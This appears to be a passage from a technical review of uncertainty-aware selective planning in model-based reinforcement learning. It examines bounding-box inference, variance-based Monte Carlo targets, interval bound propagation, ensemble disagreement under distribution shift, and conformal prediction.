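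Such a temperature would also rule out harmless predictions, as in the wet-floor example. Here it would rule out even a prediction of two equally likely targets only 0.025 apart. The agent would also need the exact variance, since a sampled variance of zero gets full weight even at $\tau = 0.00003$. In the experiment, the sweep selected the lowest temperature on the grid, 0.001, for MCTV with 40 rollouts and the highest, 10, for MCTV with 10 rollouts. This suggests that no temperature on the grid worked well.

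### How much depends on independence

The drop from 1/9 to 1/59,049 comes entirely from drawing the lights separately. Talvitie and colleagues defend this choice by noting that all variables are independent in a deterministic system. That is true for a model whose input includes the full state, because each light's next value is then certain. But the one-step model's input leaves out the previous status reading, which determines all the prize lights, so the lights are perfectly correlated given that input.

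*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) uses a coin to make the same point. In one model, the tosses are independent, each with a 1/3 chance of tails. In the other, there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both models make the same prediction for any single toss, so no test on single tosses can tell them apart. But the probability of $n$ tails in a row is $1/3^n$ under the first model and $1/3$ under the second. Similarly, no test on single prize lights would reveal the fault in the Go-Right-10 model, because its prediction for each light is the best that a one-step model can make.

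Wen and colleagues also prove that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that picks the best action according to its predicted joint distribution loses at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of that prediction from the correct one. For $n$ prize lights drawn separately, the divergence is about $0.64(n-1)$. With two lights the bound is already 1.13, which is uninformative because no agent can lose more than 1. A model that drew the lights together with the right probabilities would have a divergence of zero.

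Such a model would remove the problem. It would predict a win on a third of entries whether there are two lights or ten, so the variance of the target would be $0.22D^2$ in both tasks. Its average target would also be right for this agent, because the value table ignores the previous status reading too and should learn the average over wins and losses. Go-Right-10 is therefore evidence mainly against using the variance of a model that fails to capture how its variables depend on each other, and only weak evidence against using the variance of a model that captures this.

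The prize lights are an extreme case, but many models ignore dependencies between the things they predict. *Smaller World Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a model of video games that samples the parts of its internal representation independently, and lists this as a limitation. Predicting each part given the ones before it might fix errors such as duplicated objects, but could slow down both training and simulation. The problem also arises outside reinforcement learning. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) argues that analysts should treat independence as a substantive assumption, not a convenient default. For example, if two beneficial treatment effects tend to occur together, assuming independence can understate the chance that both turn out well.

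Talvitie and colleagues would answer that independence is only one way to get a small variance. They point out that one could alter the task to make the variance arbitrarily small while the model stays just as inadequate. They are right, but a small variance does harm only if the probabilities behind it are wrong. In Go-Right-10 the probabilities are wrong because of the independence assumption, and on the wet floor they were wrong because the weather had changed. The argument for using the range is that an agent usually can't tell whether its probabilities are right, and with the range it doesn't need to.

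### A walk that isn't worth taking

If BBI overvalued going right, its agent could reach the prize in Go-Right and score well without having learned correct values. To check this, Talvitie and colleagues repeated the experiments with $\gamma = 0.85$. After discounting, the penalties for walking to the prize total 5.35 and the prize is worth at most 3.94, so even a perfectly timed walk has a return of about −1.4. The best policy is to always go left, which has a return of 0. All the agents learned never to go right, in both versions of the hallway.

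The control rules out gross optimism, but it isn't very sensitive. An agent could overvalue the walk by 1 and still pass, because it would still prefer to stay at the left end. Agents that freely use the expectation model pass easily, since that model never predicts a win. The sweep also chose $\tau = 10$ for BBI in the control, compared with 1 in Go-Right and 0.1 in Go-Right-10, so the BBI agent relied more on this pessimistic model than it had in the main experiments. A stronger reason to doubt the optimism explanation is that BBI uses its bounds only to compute weights.

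### Evidence from a task built to expose a fault

Talvitie and colleagues designed Go-Right-10 to make variance fail. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls such tasks diagnostic environments and recommends them as the first step in testing an algorithm, because the experimenter can isolate one issue and be fairly sure of the outcome in advance. Its classic example is Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem from 1995 in which temporal-difference learning diverges when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Researchers later found on the same problem that some changes to the algorithm, such as adaptive step sizes, seem to prevent the divergence, although no theory predicts this. Another algorithm that should converge in theory converged very poorly in practice.

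One clear counterexample refutes a general claim, however contrived it is, so Go-Right-10 is enough to refute the claim that a low variance of TD targets makes a model safe to plan with. The task also shows the mechanism, since only the number of lights changed between the two versions.

It can't show how often the problem arises, which depends on how many real tasks tie a large reward to several variables at once and how many models treat those variables as independent. The design also affects how the methods rank. For example, a task with rare but truly random slips would favour MCTV over BBI. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns that researchers may accidentally design environments that favour their own algorithms, and suggests established benchmarks as the next step. Aminmansour and colleagues, including Talvitie, followed this order in their work on hallucinated values.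 They built a small grid world with a border of unreachable states to demonstrate the fault, then found the same behaviour in three standard tasks not designed to produce it.

Go-Right also gives BBI an advantage that an agent in a new environment wouldn't have. Talvitie and colleagues knew the exact minimum and maximum of every variable after every step, and they wrote those bounds into the model by hand.

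## Whether bounds still help when the model is learned

A learning agent has to estimate the bounds from its own data, using a model that may be wrong in ways nobody designed. Talvitie and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments with models that the agent trained while it learned its action values. The results were more mixed than with the handwritten models, partly because some learned models give much looser bounds than others.

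### Output bounds and outcome bounds

Suppose the agent is at position 9 in the Go-Right hallway and simulates a step right, into the prize location. The expectation model predicts a brightness of one third for each prize light. Since the input is a single known state, the model has only one possible output, and bounds on that output have zero width. But each light will actually be either off or on, so bounds on its brightness should run from 0 to 1.

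Talvitie and colleagues distinguish output bounds, which reflect only uncertainty about the input, from outcome bounds, which also reflect the model's own error. Bounding-box inference (BBI) passes boxes of states through the model and the value function $\hat q$. It uses output bounds for $\hat q$, because the TD target contains whatever $\hat q$ returns, right or wrong, and outcome bounds for the next state and the reward. If it used output bounds for the next state and reward too, a rollout from a known state would produce boxes of zero width, and the agent would trust every prediction completely.

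### Computing the bounds

A linear model predicts a weighted sum of features, $\hat f(x)=\sum_i\theta_i\phi_i(x)$. To get the upper output bound for a box $B$, the agent gives each feature with a positive weight its largest value in the box, and each feature with a negative weight its smallest:

$$\overline f(B)=\sum_{\theta_i>0}\theta_i\,\overline\phi_i(B)+\sum_{\theta_i<0}\theta_i\,\underline\phi_i(B).$$

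The lower bound swaps the largest and smallest values used in the upper bound. For example, if the model is $2x-y$ and both variables lie between 0 and 1, the upper bound is $2\times1-0=2$ and the lower bound is $2\times0-1=-1$.

For outcome bounds, the agent also stores its most extreme errors. If real outcomes have fallen as far as 0.4 below the prediction and 0.3 above it, the outcome bounds are −1.4 and 2.3. A single pair of extremes for the whole environment would help little with selective planning, because it widens the bounds on every prediction by 0.7, even the perfect ones. Talvitie and colleagues suggest dividing the inputs into bins and storing a pair for each bin. They describe these rules for linear models but ran their experiments with trees and neural networks.

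A regression tree sorts each input through yes-or-no tests, such as whether the position is above 8.5, until it reaches a leaf. The leaf predicts the average outcome of the training data that reached it and also stores the lowest and highest of those outcomes. Given a box of states, the agent follows one branch if a test has the same answer for every state in the box, and both branches if it doesn't. It then takes the lowest minimum and the highest maximum among the leaves it reaches.

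Suppose one leaf covers steps right from positions below 8.5, where a prize light never came on, and another covers steps from position 9, where it came on a third of the time. For a box of positions from 8 to 9, the agent reaches both leaves, so the output bounds are 0 and one third, and the outcome bounds are 0 and 1. When each test uses a single variable, this rule does not itself loosen the bounds, because the agent reaches a leaf only if some state in the box belongs there.

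A feed-forward neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The agent applies the linear rule to each unit's weighted sum, passes both bounds through the activation function, and uses the results as the box for the next layer. This works for any activation function that never decreases. For example, if a unit's weighted sum is $2x-y$, the box above gives it bounds of −1 and 2, which ReLU turns into 0 and 2. Researchers who verify neural networks use the same procedure, called interval bound propagation.

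### What quantile bounds leave out

Because a neural network has no leaves in which to store extremes, as a tree does, Talvitie and colleagues bounded outcomes by training the network to predict the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles of each outcome, alongside the average. They used the pinball loss. For a predicted 0.95 quantile $\chi$ and a real outcome $y$, this loss is $0.95(y-\chi)$ if the outcome is higher than the prediction and $0.05(\chi-y)$ if it is lower. A small increase in $\chi$ reduces the expected loss at a rate of $0.95\,P(y>\chi)$ and increases it at a rate of $0.05\,P(y<\chi)$. The two rates balance when 5% of outcomes lie above $\chi$. To bound the outcomes for a box, the agent takes the maximum of the high quantile and the minimum of the low quantile over the box.

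These bounds are only partly distribution-insensitive. If the model raises the chance that a prize light comes on from 10% to 50%, the 0.95 quantile stays at 1. But if it lowers the chance from 6% to 4%, the quantile falls from 1 to 0, and the bounds exclude the win. If a robot slips on 1% of its tries, both quantiles correspond to no slip, so the bounds have zero width and no temperature can reduce the target's weight. Forty sampled rollouts would include at least one slip 33% of the time, so the Monte Carlo target range (MCTR) would sometimes reflect uncertainty that the bounds miss.

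Quantile bounds also don't guarantee that the average lies inside the box, and the range limits the error of an expectation model's target only if it does. For example, a variable that equals 0 in 99 cases and 100 in one case has an average of 1, but both of its quantiles are 0, so the predicted state lies outside the box.

The extremes stored in a tree avoid this problem, because an outcome has to occur only once in a leaf for the leaf's bounds to include it. But this also means that a single faulty sensor reading can make those bounds too wide from then on.

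### Trees and networks in the hallway

The agents again trained on random behaviour, in runs of about 300,000 steps. They learned a separate model for each state variable and for the reward, and each model predicted the change in its variable. Talvitie and colleagues tuned the step size and temperature as before, but chose the settings for model learning informally. They compared BBI with MCTR and Monte Carlo target variance (MCTV), each with 40 rollouts. Another agent, labelled "Sufficient", used plain MVE with a learned model that also received the previous status reading, so that model could in principle have learned to predict perfectly.

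With regression trees in Go-Right, the Sufficient agent eventually did about as well as an agent with a perfect model. All three selective agents beat Q-learning. MCTV did slightly better than BBI and MCTR, which performed almost identically, so ignoring the probabilities brought no benefit when they were reasonably informative.

In Go-Right-10, both Monte Carlo agents failed, while BBI still beat Q-learning. The tree models drew each variable from a normal distribution with the leaf's mean and variance. A light counts as on in the value table when its draw exceeds 0.5. If a light comes on in a third of cases, this happens about 36% of the time, so all ten lights count as on in about one draw in 26,000. The learned trees therefore had the same fault as the handwritten sampling model, but their stored extremes could still include the win. The Sufficient agent also failed badly, which shows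 that giving a model enough information doesn't ensure that it learns to use that information.

The networks had one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units and a linear output layer. For the Monte Carlo methods, Talvitie and colleagues trained an implicit quantile network, which learns to output any requested quantile, so the agent can draw samples by requesting random quantiles. In both tasks, the Sufficient agent did poorly and BBI beat Q-learning. But in Go-Right-10, BBI did notably worse than it had with handwritten models or trees, while MCTV and MCTR, which should have failed, did well.

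In the control with $\gamma=0.85$, all the selective agents with learned models stayed left, but the Sufficient agent with a network sometimes overvalued going right.

### An explanation after the fact

The network results contradicted the predictions of Talvitie and colleagues. To find out why, they took BBI with a handwritten model as the ideal and subtracted its uncertainty from each learned model's estimate. For each episode they recorded the median difference over all planning and rollout steps, then averaged these medians over the trials.

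BBI often overestimated uncertainty with networks but not with trees. The Monte Carlo methods often underestimated it with trees, and did so less with networks. These errors fit both the pattern of successes and failures and the tuned temperatures in Go-Right-10, where the sweep selected $\tau=1$ for BBI with a network and $\tau=0.1$ with trees. Since BBI still performed worse with a network at the higher temperature, its bounds were probably too wide by different factors in different places.

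Talvitie and colleagues then examined the networks' rollouts to see why sampling had worked. Entering the prize location is fairly rare in the training data, and the networks generally failed to learn that the prize lights could come on. In a third of the samples, the status light was at full brightness but the prize lights were off. The agent hardly ever encounters that state, so the state's value was still near zero. The other samples showed an ordinary loss, which has a fairly high value because the agent can step out and try again. The sampled targets therefore varied a lot, which MCTV and MCTR detected. With the trees and handwritten models, most samples had been impossible states with nearly equal values, so the targets hardly varied.

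The explanation is plausible, and it agrees with the general claim that sampling depends on the model's probabilities. But that claim would also have explained the opposite result, if the Monte Carlo methods had failed. Testing the explanation would require a prediction made in advance. For example, if the explanation is right, training the network until it learns that the lights can come on separately should make MCTV worse, even though the model has improved.

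The measured part of the explanation also has weaknesses. Few simulated steps enter the prize location, so the median over all steps could look normal even if the estimates at those few steps were badly wrong. The measure also compares MCTV's variances with BBI's ranges. Targets that span a range $D$ have a variance of at most about $D^2/4$, so even the exact variance counts as an underestimate whenever $D$ is below 4. Finally, because BBI is the reference, the analysis measures how closely each estimate agrees with BBI, not how well it predicts errors in the TD target.

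### Why box bounds become loose

The evidence that BBI overestimates uncertainty with networks is stronger, because the mechanism is clear. A box records a minimum and maximum for each variable but no relationship between variables. For $2x-y$ with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, the box gives bounds of −1 and 2. If $y$ always equals $x$, the expression is just $x$, and its true range is 0 to 1. The upper bound of 2 requires $x=1$ and $y=0$, which can't happen. Specialists in interval arithmetic call this the dependency problem.

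Networks routinely create such relationships because units in the same layer share inputs. Suppose a network predicts a variable $x$ that never changes. Two hidden units both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the output is twice the first minus the second, so the prediction is exactly $x$ for any $x$ between 0 and 1. But if the agent passes the box [0, 1] through this network, it gets [−1, 2]. Feeding each box back in for the next step of the rollout gives [−2, 4], then [−4, 8], then [−8, 16]. After four simulated steps, the most these agents used in the hallway, the box is 24 wide, while the true range is still 1 wide.

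Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, calculated how fast this happens in a simplified network whose layers are random rotations. A rotation doesn't change the size of a set, but a box drawn around a rotated box is bigger than the original. With $n$ units per layer and $k$ layers, interval bound propagation multiplies the width by about

$$\left(\sqrt{2n/\pi}\right)^k,$$

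while the smallest box around the true set is wider than the original by only one such factor, however many layers there are. With 64 units, the factor is about 6.4, so after three layers the bounds are some 260 times as wide as the input box instead of 6.4 times.

The hallway networks had only one hidden layer, so most of BBI's compounding there must have come from feeding each step's box into the next. Real networks also aren't random rotations, but Krukowski and colleagues found the same problem in trained image classifiers. Interval bound propagation often gave only the bounds 0 and 1 for a predicted probability, even for moderate changes to the input.

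Predicting changes instead of next states also makes the bounds looser. The status light can jump from 0 to 10 or drop from 10 to 0. If a box bounds its current brightness between 0 and 10, and the model predicts a change between −10 and 10, adding the two ranges gives a next brightness between −10 and 20. The agent can avoid this by clipping boxes to each variable's limits, if it knows them.

### Tighter bounds and their cost

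Talvitie and colleagues ask whether a richer representation could give tighter bounds efficiently. Researchers in interval analysis and neural-network verification have developed several richer representations, most of which track how quantities depend on each other.

Affine arithmetic writes every quantity as a linear expression in shared variables that range from −1 to 1. If $x=0.5+0.5t$ and $y$ equals $x$, then $2x-y$ simplifies to $0.5+0.5t$, which gives the correct range of 0 to 1. ReLU isn't linear, so where a unit's input could be positive or negative, the method substitutes a straight line and adds a new variable for the gap. For an input $t$ between −1 and 1, for example, the line $0.25+0.5t$ is never off by more than 0.25. Krukowski and colleagues found that affine arithmetic gave much tighter bounds than plain intervals, often close to the spread of outputs from 1,000 random inputs.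 The amount of computation depends on the input, because each ReLU that needs this approximation adds a variable. A related method, doubleton arithmetic, gave similar bounds, but its computation grows with the cube of the widest layer's width, and it was too slow even for a small image classifier.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced symbolic interval propagation for networks. The method keeps linear expressions for each unit's upper and lower bounds, and its bounds are never wider than those of plain intervals. In a small example in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020), plain intervals bound the output between −5 and 7, and symbolic intervals bound it between −1 and 3. CROWN, a widely used related method, derives its linear bounds by working backwards from the output.

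*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reports that interval bound propagation takes as much computation as four evaluations of the network, while linear bounds take a number of evaluations proportional to the number of inputs. The state in Go-Right-10 has only 12 variables, so linear bounds on the network there might take about as much computation as the 40 rollouts that MCTV and MCTR already use. They would take far more with images as inputs.

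An agent can also split a box into smaller ones and bound each separately. In the example where $y$ equals $x$, cutting the range of $x$ in half reduces the width of the bounds from 3 to 2, and cutting it into ten pieces reduces the width to 1.2. But the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of variables. Halving the range of all 12 variables in Go-Right-10 would produce 4,096 boxes. Verification tools choose their splits carefully and stop at a time limit. The default limit is 360 seconds in the tool that *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, so an agent that used all of it once per real step would need over a year for 100,000 steps. Users can instead skip the splitting and get the plain CROWN bound quickly. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) gets tighter bounds by enclosing each layer's values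 in a shape with slanted sides, but this requires computationally intensive optimization at every layer.

Some of these methods already work with learned dynamics. *BaB-ND* (2024) combines splitting with CROWN-style bounds to plan robot pushing, sorting and rope-routing tasks, using a neural network as the model. The bounds help it find good plans in a large set of possible ones. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, run many bound calculations at once on a graphics processor, fast enough for a planner to use them while a robot moves. They represent a set of states by a linear or nearly linear expression plus an interval for the remaining error, which preserves much of the information a box discards. They tested the method on pushing objects and flying a quadrotor, including on real hardware,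 and on systems with up to 72 dimensions. They also train the networks to have small reachable sets, which makes the bounds tighter, but they note that excess width can still build up over long rollouts. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility in Model Predictive Control* (2025) still uses plain boxes, which it passes through learned dynamics.

But these methods bound the network's output. Shen and Chou enclose everything the network could predict from a set of possible initial states. If the network is wrong about the world, the enclosure can be correct and still leave out what really happens. A BBI agent would have to add an estimate of the model's error at each step, and no bounding technique can reduce that error. The agent would also need bounds on $\hat q$ and on the set of possible greedy actions, whereas Shen and Chou bound the result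 of a fixed sequence of actions. The tighter methods could remove the slack that seems to have hurt BBI with networks, but they wouldn't fix quantiles that miss a rare outcome. The rounding errors that *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) identifies in verified networks are minor for planning compared with that problem.

### Acrobot, with and without a distraction

Talvitie and colleagues also tested learned models on Acrobot, the arm-swinging task. The agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it succeeds, with no discounting. Their variant, Distractrobot, adds an irrelevant variable that changes randomly at every step. To keep the models inaccurate, they limited the trees to 100 leaves and the networks to 8 hidden units. This time the agents acted greedily, so bad planning could also make the training data worse.

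The value function was linear, with features from dozens of grids laid over the state space. In each grid, exactly one cell is on at a time, and BBI can use this to narrow its bounds. If three cells have weights of 1, 2 and 3, treating them as independent gives a total between 0 and 6, while knowing that exactly one is on gives 1 to 3. The bounds are still somewhat loose because the agent takes each grid's extreme separately, even if no single state produces all the extremes together.

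Plain MVE did notably worse than Q-learning in all four combinations of task and model. Selective planning prevented the worst damage, but no single measure was consistently best. The table gives the results of all eight learned-model experiments. Talvitie and colleagues report 1SPV and 1SPR, which measure predicted states, only for the two Acrobot tasks.

| Task | Model | Results among selective agents | BBI compared with Q-learning |
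|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Right | Trees | MCTV slightly ahead | Better |
| Go-Right-10 | Trees | BBI best; MCTV and MCTR failed | Better |
| Go-Right | Networks | No clear ranking reported | Better |
| Go-Right-10 | Networks | MCTV and MCTR did well | Better, but by less than with trees |
| Acrobot | Trees | 1SPV best | Similar |
| Acrobot | Networks | MCTV learned quickly; MCTR did poorly | Similar |
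| Distractrobot | Trees | MCTV slightly ahead early on | Better |
| Distractrobot | Networks | Range measures clearly ahead of variance measures | Better |

1SPV's strong result is awkward for the thesis, because this measure ignores TD targets and depends fully on the predicted probabilities. Abbas and colleagues had already used it successfully on Acrobot. Talvitie and colleagues say that they don't know why it did so well. One clue is that the sweep chose a step size of 0.5 for 1SPV but 0.1 or 0.2 for the other selective agents and Q-learning, although 0.5 was available for them too. Perhaps 1SPV's targets were steady enough to allow larger steps. In Distractrobot, where the random variable adds to the predicted variance at every step, 1SPV lost its advantage.

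Step sizes also complicate the comparison with Q-learning. Talvitie and colleagues chose Q-learning's step size by its performance at the end of training. For a planning agent, they first looked for settings that ended above Q-learning, then picked the one with the largest total improvement over the whole run. Only the planners' rule rewards fast early learning. In Distractrobot with trees, every selective agent got a step size of 0.2, while Q-learning got 0.1. The selective agents were ahead mainly early in training, and their larger steps may account for part of that lead.

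### Does good selective planning require ranges?

The abstract's claim that "best results require distribution insensitive inference" is stronger than the learned-model experiments support. A variance measure did better in four of them, though only slightly in two. Range measures did clearly better in two, one of which was the hallway designed to make variance fail.

Talvitie and colleagues summarize the Acrobot and Distractrobot results more favourably. They write that "inference-based and/or range-based" methods learned fastest in three of the four experiments, which is consistent with their hypotheses. But that description covers four of the five selective measures, all except 1SPV. If all five were equally good and luck decided each experiment, one of those four would still learn fastest in at least three of the four experiments 82% of the time. And in two of the three experiments they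 count, the method that learned fastest was MCTV, which uses variance.

The results better support a claim about robustness, which is closer to the paper's own conclusion. MCTV, MCTR and BBI were tested in all eight experiments, and of these only BBI never did clearly worse than Q-learning. Its losses to MCTV were mostly small, and it succeeded in Go-Right-10 with trees, where MCTV failed. Someone who can't check a model's probabilities, and for whom failure would be serious, could reasonably accept those losses in exchange for robustness. The case for BBI over 1SPV is weaker, because 1SPV also avoided failure in the Acrobot tasks and is much simpler.

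Even the robustness claim depends on tuning that wouldn't be practical on a new task. For BBI with trees, the sweep selected a temperature of 10 in Acrobot and 0.1 in Distractrobot, although the tasks differ only by an irrelevant variable. The sweep tested 20 combinations of step size and temperature, with ten trials each. At about 100,000 steps per trial, that is about 20 million steps for each method, even though the technique is meant to save real experience. Anyone using BBI on a physical robot would have to guess the temperature, and the experiments don't show how it performs when the guess is wrong.

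The tasks are also small, with agents observing between four and twelve variables, and the Acrobot models were deliberately weak. Talvitie and colleagues have published their code, but no other group appears to have published a replication or tested BBI with tighter bounds.

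## Whether uncertainty estimates hold on unfamiliar inputs

In the hallway, the agents collected plenty of data about a small environment, so their learned models failed mostly because they were too simple or lacked an input, and rarely because a situation was new. An agent in a larger environment also encounters off-distribution inputs, meaning states and actions unlike those in its training data. Talvitie and colleagues left this problem to future work, noting that learned bounds may themselves be based on too little data or generalize poorly.

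### Narrow bounds where there are no data

Model inadequacy leaves evidence in the training data. On the wet floor, the robot's data contained slips, so the range included them even if the model gave them a low probability. For an off-distribution input, the data may contain no relevant outcomes. In that case, the model's set of possible outcomes is wrong, so ignoring their probabilities doesn't help.

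Suppose a robot has only walked between positions 5 and 8 of a corridor, and each step moved it by 0.9 to 1.1. A regression tree puts every position above 5 in one leaf, which stores 0.9 and 1.1 as the smallest and largest moves. Beyond position 10 the floor is ice, and a step moves the robot by 3. At position 12 the tree still predicts a move of 1.0 with a range of 0.2, but the prediction is off by 2. If each unit of position adds 1 to the value of a state and $\gamma = 0.9$, the two-step target is wrong by 1.62 while $u_2$ is only 0.16. At $\tau = 1$, this target gets 85% of the one-step target's weight.

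Learned quantiles can do even worse, because a network with ReLU units extrapolates in straight lines far from its training data. If the gap between the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles shrinks from 0.4 at position 5 to 0.1 at position 8, and the network extends that line, the gap closes at position 9. Beyond that position, the 0.95 quantile is below the 0.05 quantile.

Bounds can also be too narrow simply because data are scarce. If a leaf holds $n$ outcomes and the next one comes from the same source, each of the $n+1$ outcomes is equally likely to be the highest, and likewise the lowest. The next outcome therefore has up to a $2/(n+1)$ chance of falling outside the stored range, which is 50% for three stored outcomes and 2% for 99.

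Ensemble disagreement is the usual way to detect missing data, but how well it works depends on the type of model. Five trees trained on different resamples of the robot's steps would all predict a move of about 1.0 at position 12. Neural networks with different starting weights are more likely to disagree there.

### Imagined rollouts that return to familiar states

Most of the evidence for ensembles comes from models whose inputs are measured quantities such as joint angles. Agents that learn from camera images often use a latent model instead, which compresses the images into a short list of learned numbers and predicts how those numbers change. Dreamer's recurrent state-space model is a widely used example. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement still tracks error in such models. Two of the researchers, Frauenknecht and Trimpe, also developed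 Infoprop, which relies on disagreement.

The experiments used four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker run or hop. Each task had five training runs of a million steps with each of two versions of the latent model. Five networks trained alongside each model predicted the next latent state, and the experiments measured how much their predictions disagreed.

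For each run, they took the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. From each state they ran ten 50-step rollouts without new images, as Dreamer does to generate the experience it learns from, and ten more in which a new image corrected the latent state at every step. To measure the true error, they trained a decoder to turn latent states into body positions, then replayed the same actions in the simulator and compared the positions.

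Without new images, prediction error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement stayed low for familiar states. For unfamiliar states, it started high but soon fell to the same level, even as the predictions became less accurate. With new images, predictions from familiar states stayed accurate, and the error from unfamiliar states started high and then fell.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model pulls rollouts toward latent states that are common in its training data. Suppose the cheetah has fallen on its back, but after a few simulated steps the model predicts that it is running again. The ensemble members agree about the next stride, and their predictions may even be accurate for a running cheetah, but that agreement says nothing about the cheetah on its back. Infoprop's ensemble, which uses measured states, became unstable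 on a similar cheetah task when it started from unfamiliar states, and its disagreement stayed high. Berger and colleagues base the attractor explanation on two-dimensional plots of the rollouts and treat it as an observation that still needs a formal account.

Across 1,000 starting states per run, the imagined rollouts also systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, whereas rollouts with new images predicted rewards accurately. A trained agent's familiar states are mostly states in which it does well, so a drift toward them would raise the predicted reward. By contrast, Janner and colleagues had found that models that use measured states underestimated real returns. Berger and colleagues didn't measure how much the overestimation harms the policies that Dreamer learns.

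Choosing the unfamiliar states for their extremely high ensemble disagreement weakens one part of the result. Disagreement will usually fall after such a state, even without an attractor. This selection also leaves out any unfamiliar state on which the ensemble happened to agree. But it can't explain why disagreement stayed flat as the error grew in rollouts from familiar states.

MACURA's rule, which ends a rollout when disagreement passes a threshold, could still detect unfamiliar starting states, because disagreement is high from the beginning. Infoprop's running total would also retain this early signal. Neither would help much in rollouts from familiar states, where the signal stays flat and its running total mostly reflects the number of steps.

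Bounding boxes could fail in the same way. Suppose a model halves every state's distance from some familiar point at each step, and its outcome bounds add 0.2 to the box's width. A box 8 units wide shrinks to 4.2, then 2.3, then 1.35. If the real environment doesn't pull states together like this, the real state may soon lie outside the box. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone can't solve the problem and that latent models have to change.

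### Ranking errors and getting their size right

Even when disagreement rises and falls with the error, it can be far too small. The Robotic World Model (RWM; Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) is a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. Its follow-up, RWM-U, trains policies inside the simulator and subtracts the disagreement among five predictors from the reward. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the dynamics model and tested both it and the released version on ten 20-second recordings of the robot. The rebuilt model's losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code.

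Singh's tests supported RWM's central claim that training a model on its own multi-step rollouts makes it more accurate over long horizons than training it on single steps. Singh tested each recording with models that had not trained on it. After 368 steps, the single-step model's error was 5.9 times the multi-step model's, and it was larger on all ten recordings. On short stretches, the single-step model was slightly better at predicting one step ahead.

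One question Singh asked about the uncertainty estimate was whether predictions with more disagreement had larger errors. They did on the released model, where disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, the length of RWM's own rollouts. Disagreement also ranked errors better than the step count did.

The disagreement was also too small to be an accurate standard deviation of the errors. If it were accurate and the errors were normally distributed, 68% of them would be smaller than the disagreement. The actual share was 16% at one step and 4.6% over 100 steps. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368 steps.

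Part of the gap comes from how RWM-U builds its ensemble. The members share 89% of their parameters, so they probably make many of the same errors. Using five fully separate networks improved the ratio of error to disagreement over 100 steps by a factor of 2.0, though Singh tested them on only two recordings. The released code also averages the five predictions after each step and feeds the average back to every member, so the disagreement at step 100 reflects only one step of divergence. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%. Neither change made the disagreement large enough, and Singh notes that disagreement among members cannot measure error caused by model inadequacy.

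The variance that each member predicts couldn't fill the gap. RWM-U's code trains on the squared difference between the real outcome $y$ and a random draw from the prediction. With a predicted mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss is

$$(y-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma = 0$ however wrong the mean is. This resembles the fault that Voelcker and colleagues found in value-aware losses. On the released model, the predicted standard deviation at one step was 1,827 times smaller than the error.

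In selective planning, the temperature can compensate for uncertainty estimates that are too small by a constant factor, but not by a factor that grows with the horizon. Suppose the disagreement is 0.10 after one simulated step and 0.12 after 100, and the correct multipliers are 6.6 and 31. The corrected values are 0.66 and 3.7, so the long prediction is much worse. The raw values are in the right order but too close together. To cut the long target's weight to 1% of the short one's, the agent would need a temperature of about 0.004, which would also leave the short target with almost no weight relative to the real one-step target.

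A separate multiplier for each horizon could correct this. Singh fitted such multipliers on nine recordings and tested them on the tenth. On the released model, the share of errors within one standard deviation came within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon. Large errors remained too common, with only 84% of errors over 100 steps falling within two standard deviations instead of 95%. For newly trained models on recordings they had never seen, the multipliers met the target in only 72 of 180 comparisons, although the pooled share within one standard deviation over 100 steps was 67%.

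All the recordings are of one robot using one gait, and the released model may have been trained on them. The study therefore shows that disagreement can be much too small even on familiar inputs, and the high rank correlation may not hold on unfamiliar ones. Singh also did not train a policy.

### Conformal prediction

Singh's multipliers resemble conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into intervals with guaranteed coverage. In the usual version, split conformal prediction, the agent trains its model on one part of the data and holds back $n$ other cases for calibration. For each held-back case it computes a score, such as the absolute error $s_i = |y_i - \hat y_i|$. It then chooses a miss rate $\alpha$ and finds the $k$-th smallest score, where

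$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil .$$

Let this score be $q$. For a new input, the interval $\hat y \pm q$ contains the real outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. With 19 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 18, and the new score is among the 18 smallest of 20 with 90% probability. With only eight cases, $k$ is 9, which is more than the number of cases, so no finite interval has the guarantee. The $2/(n+1)$ calculation for stored extremes is based on the same argument.

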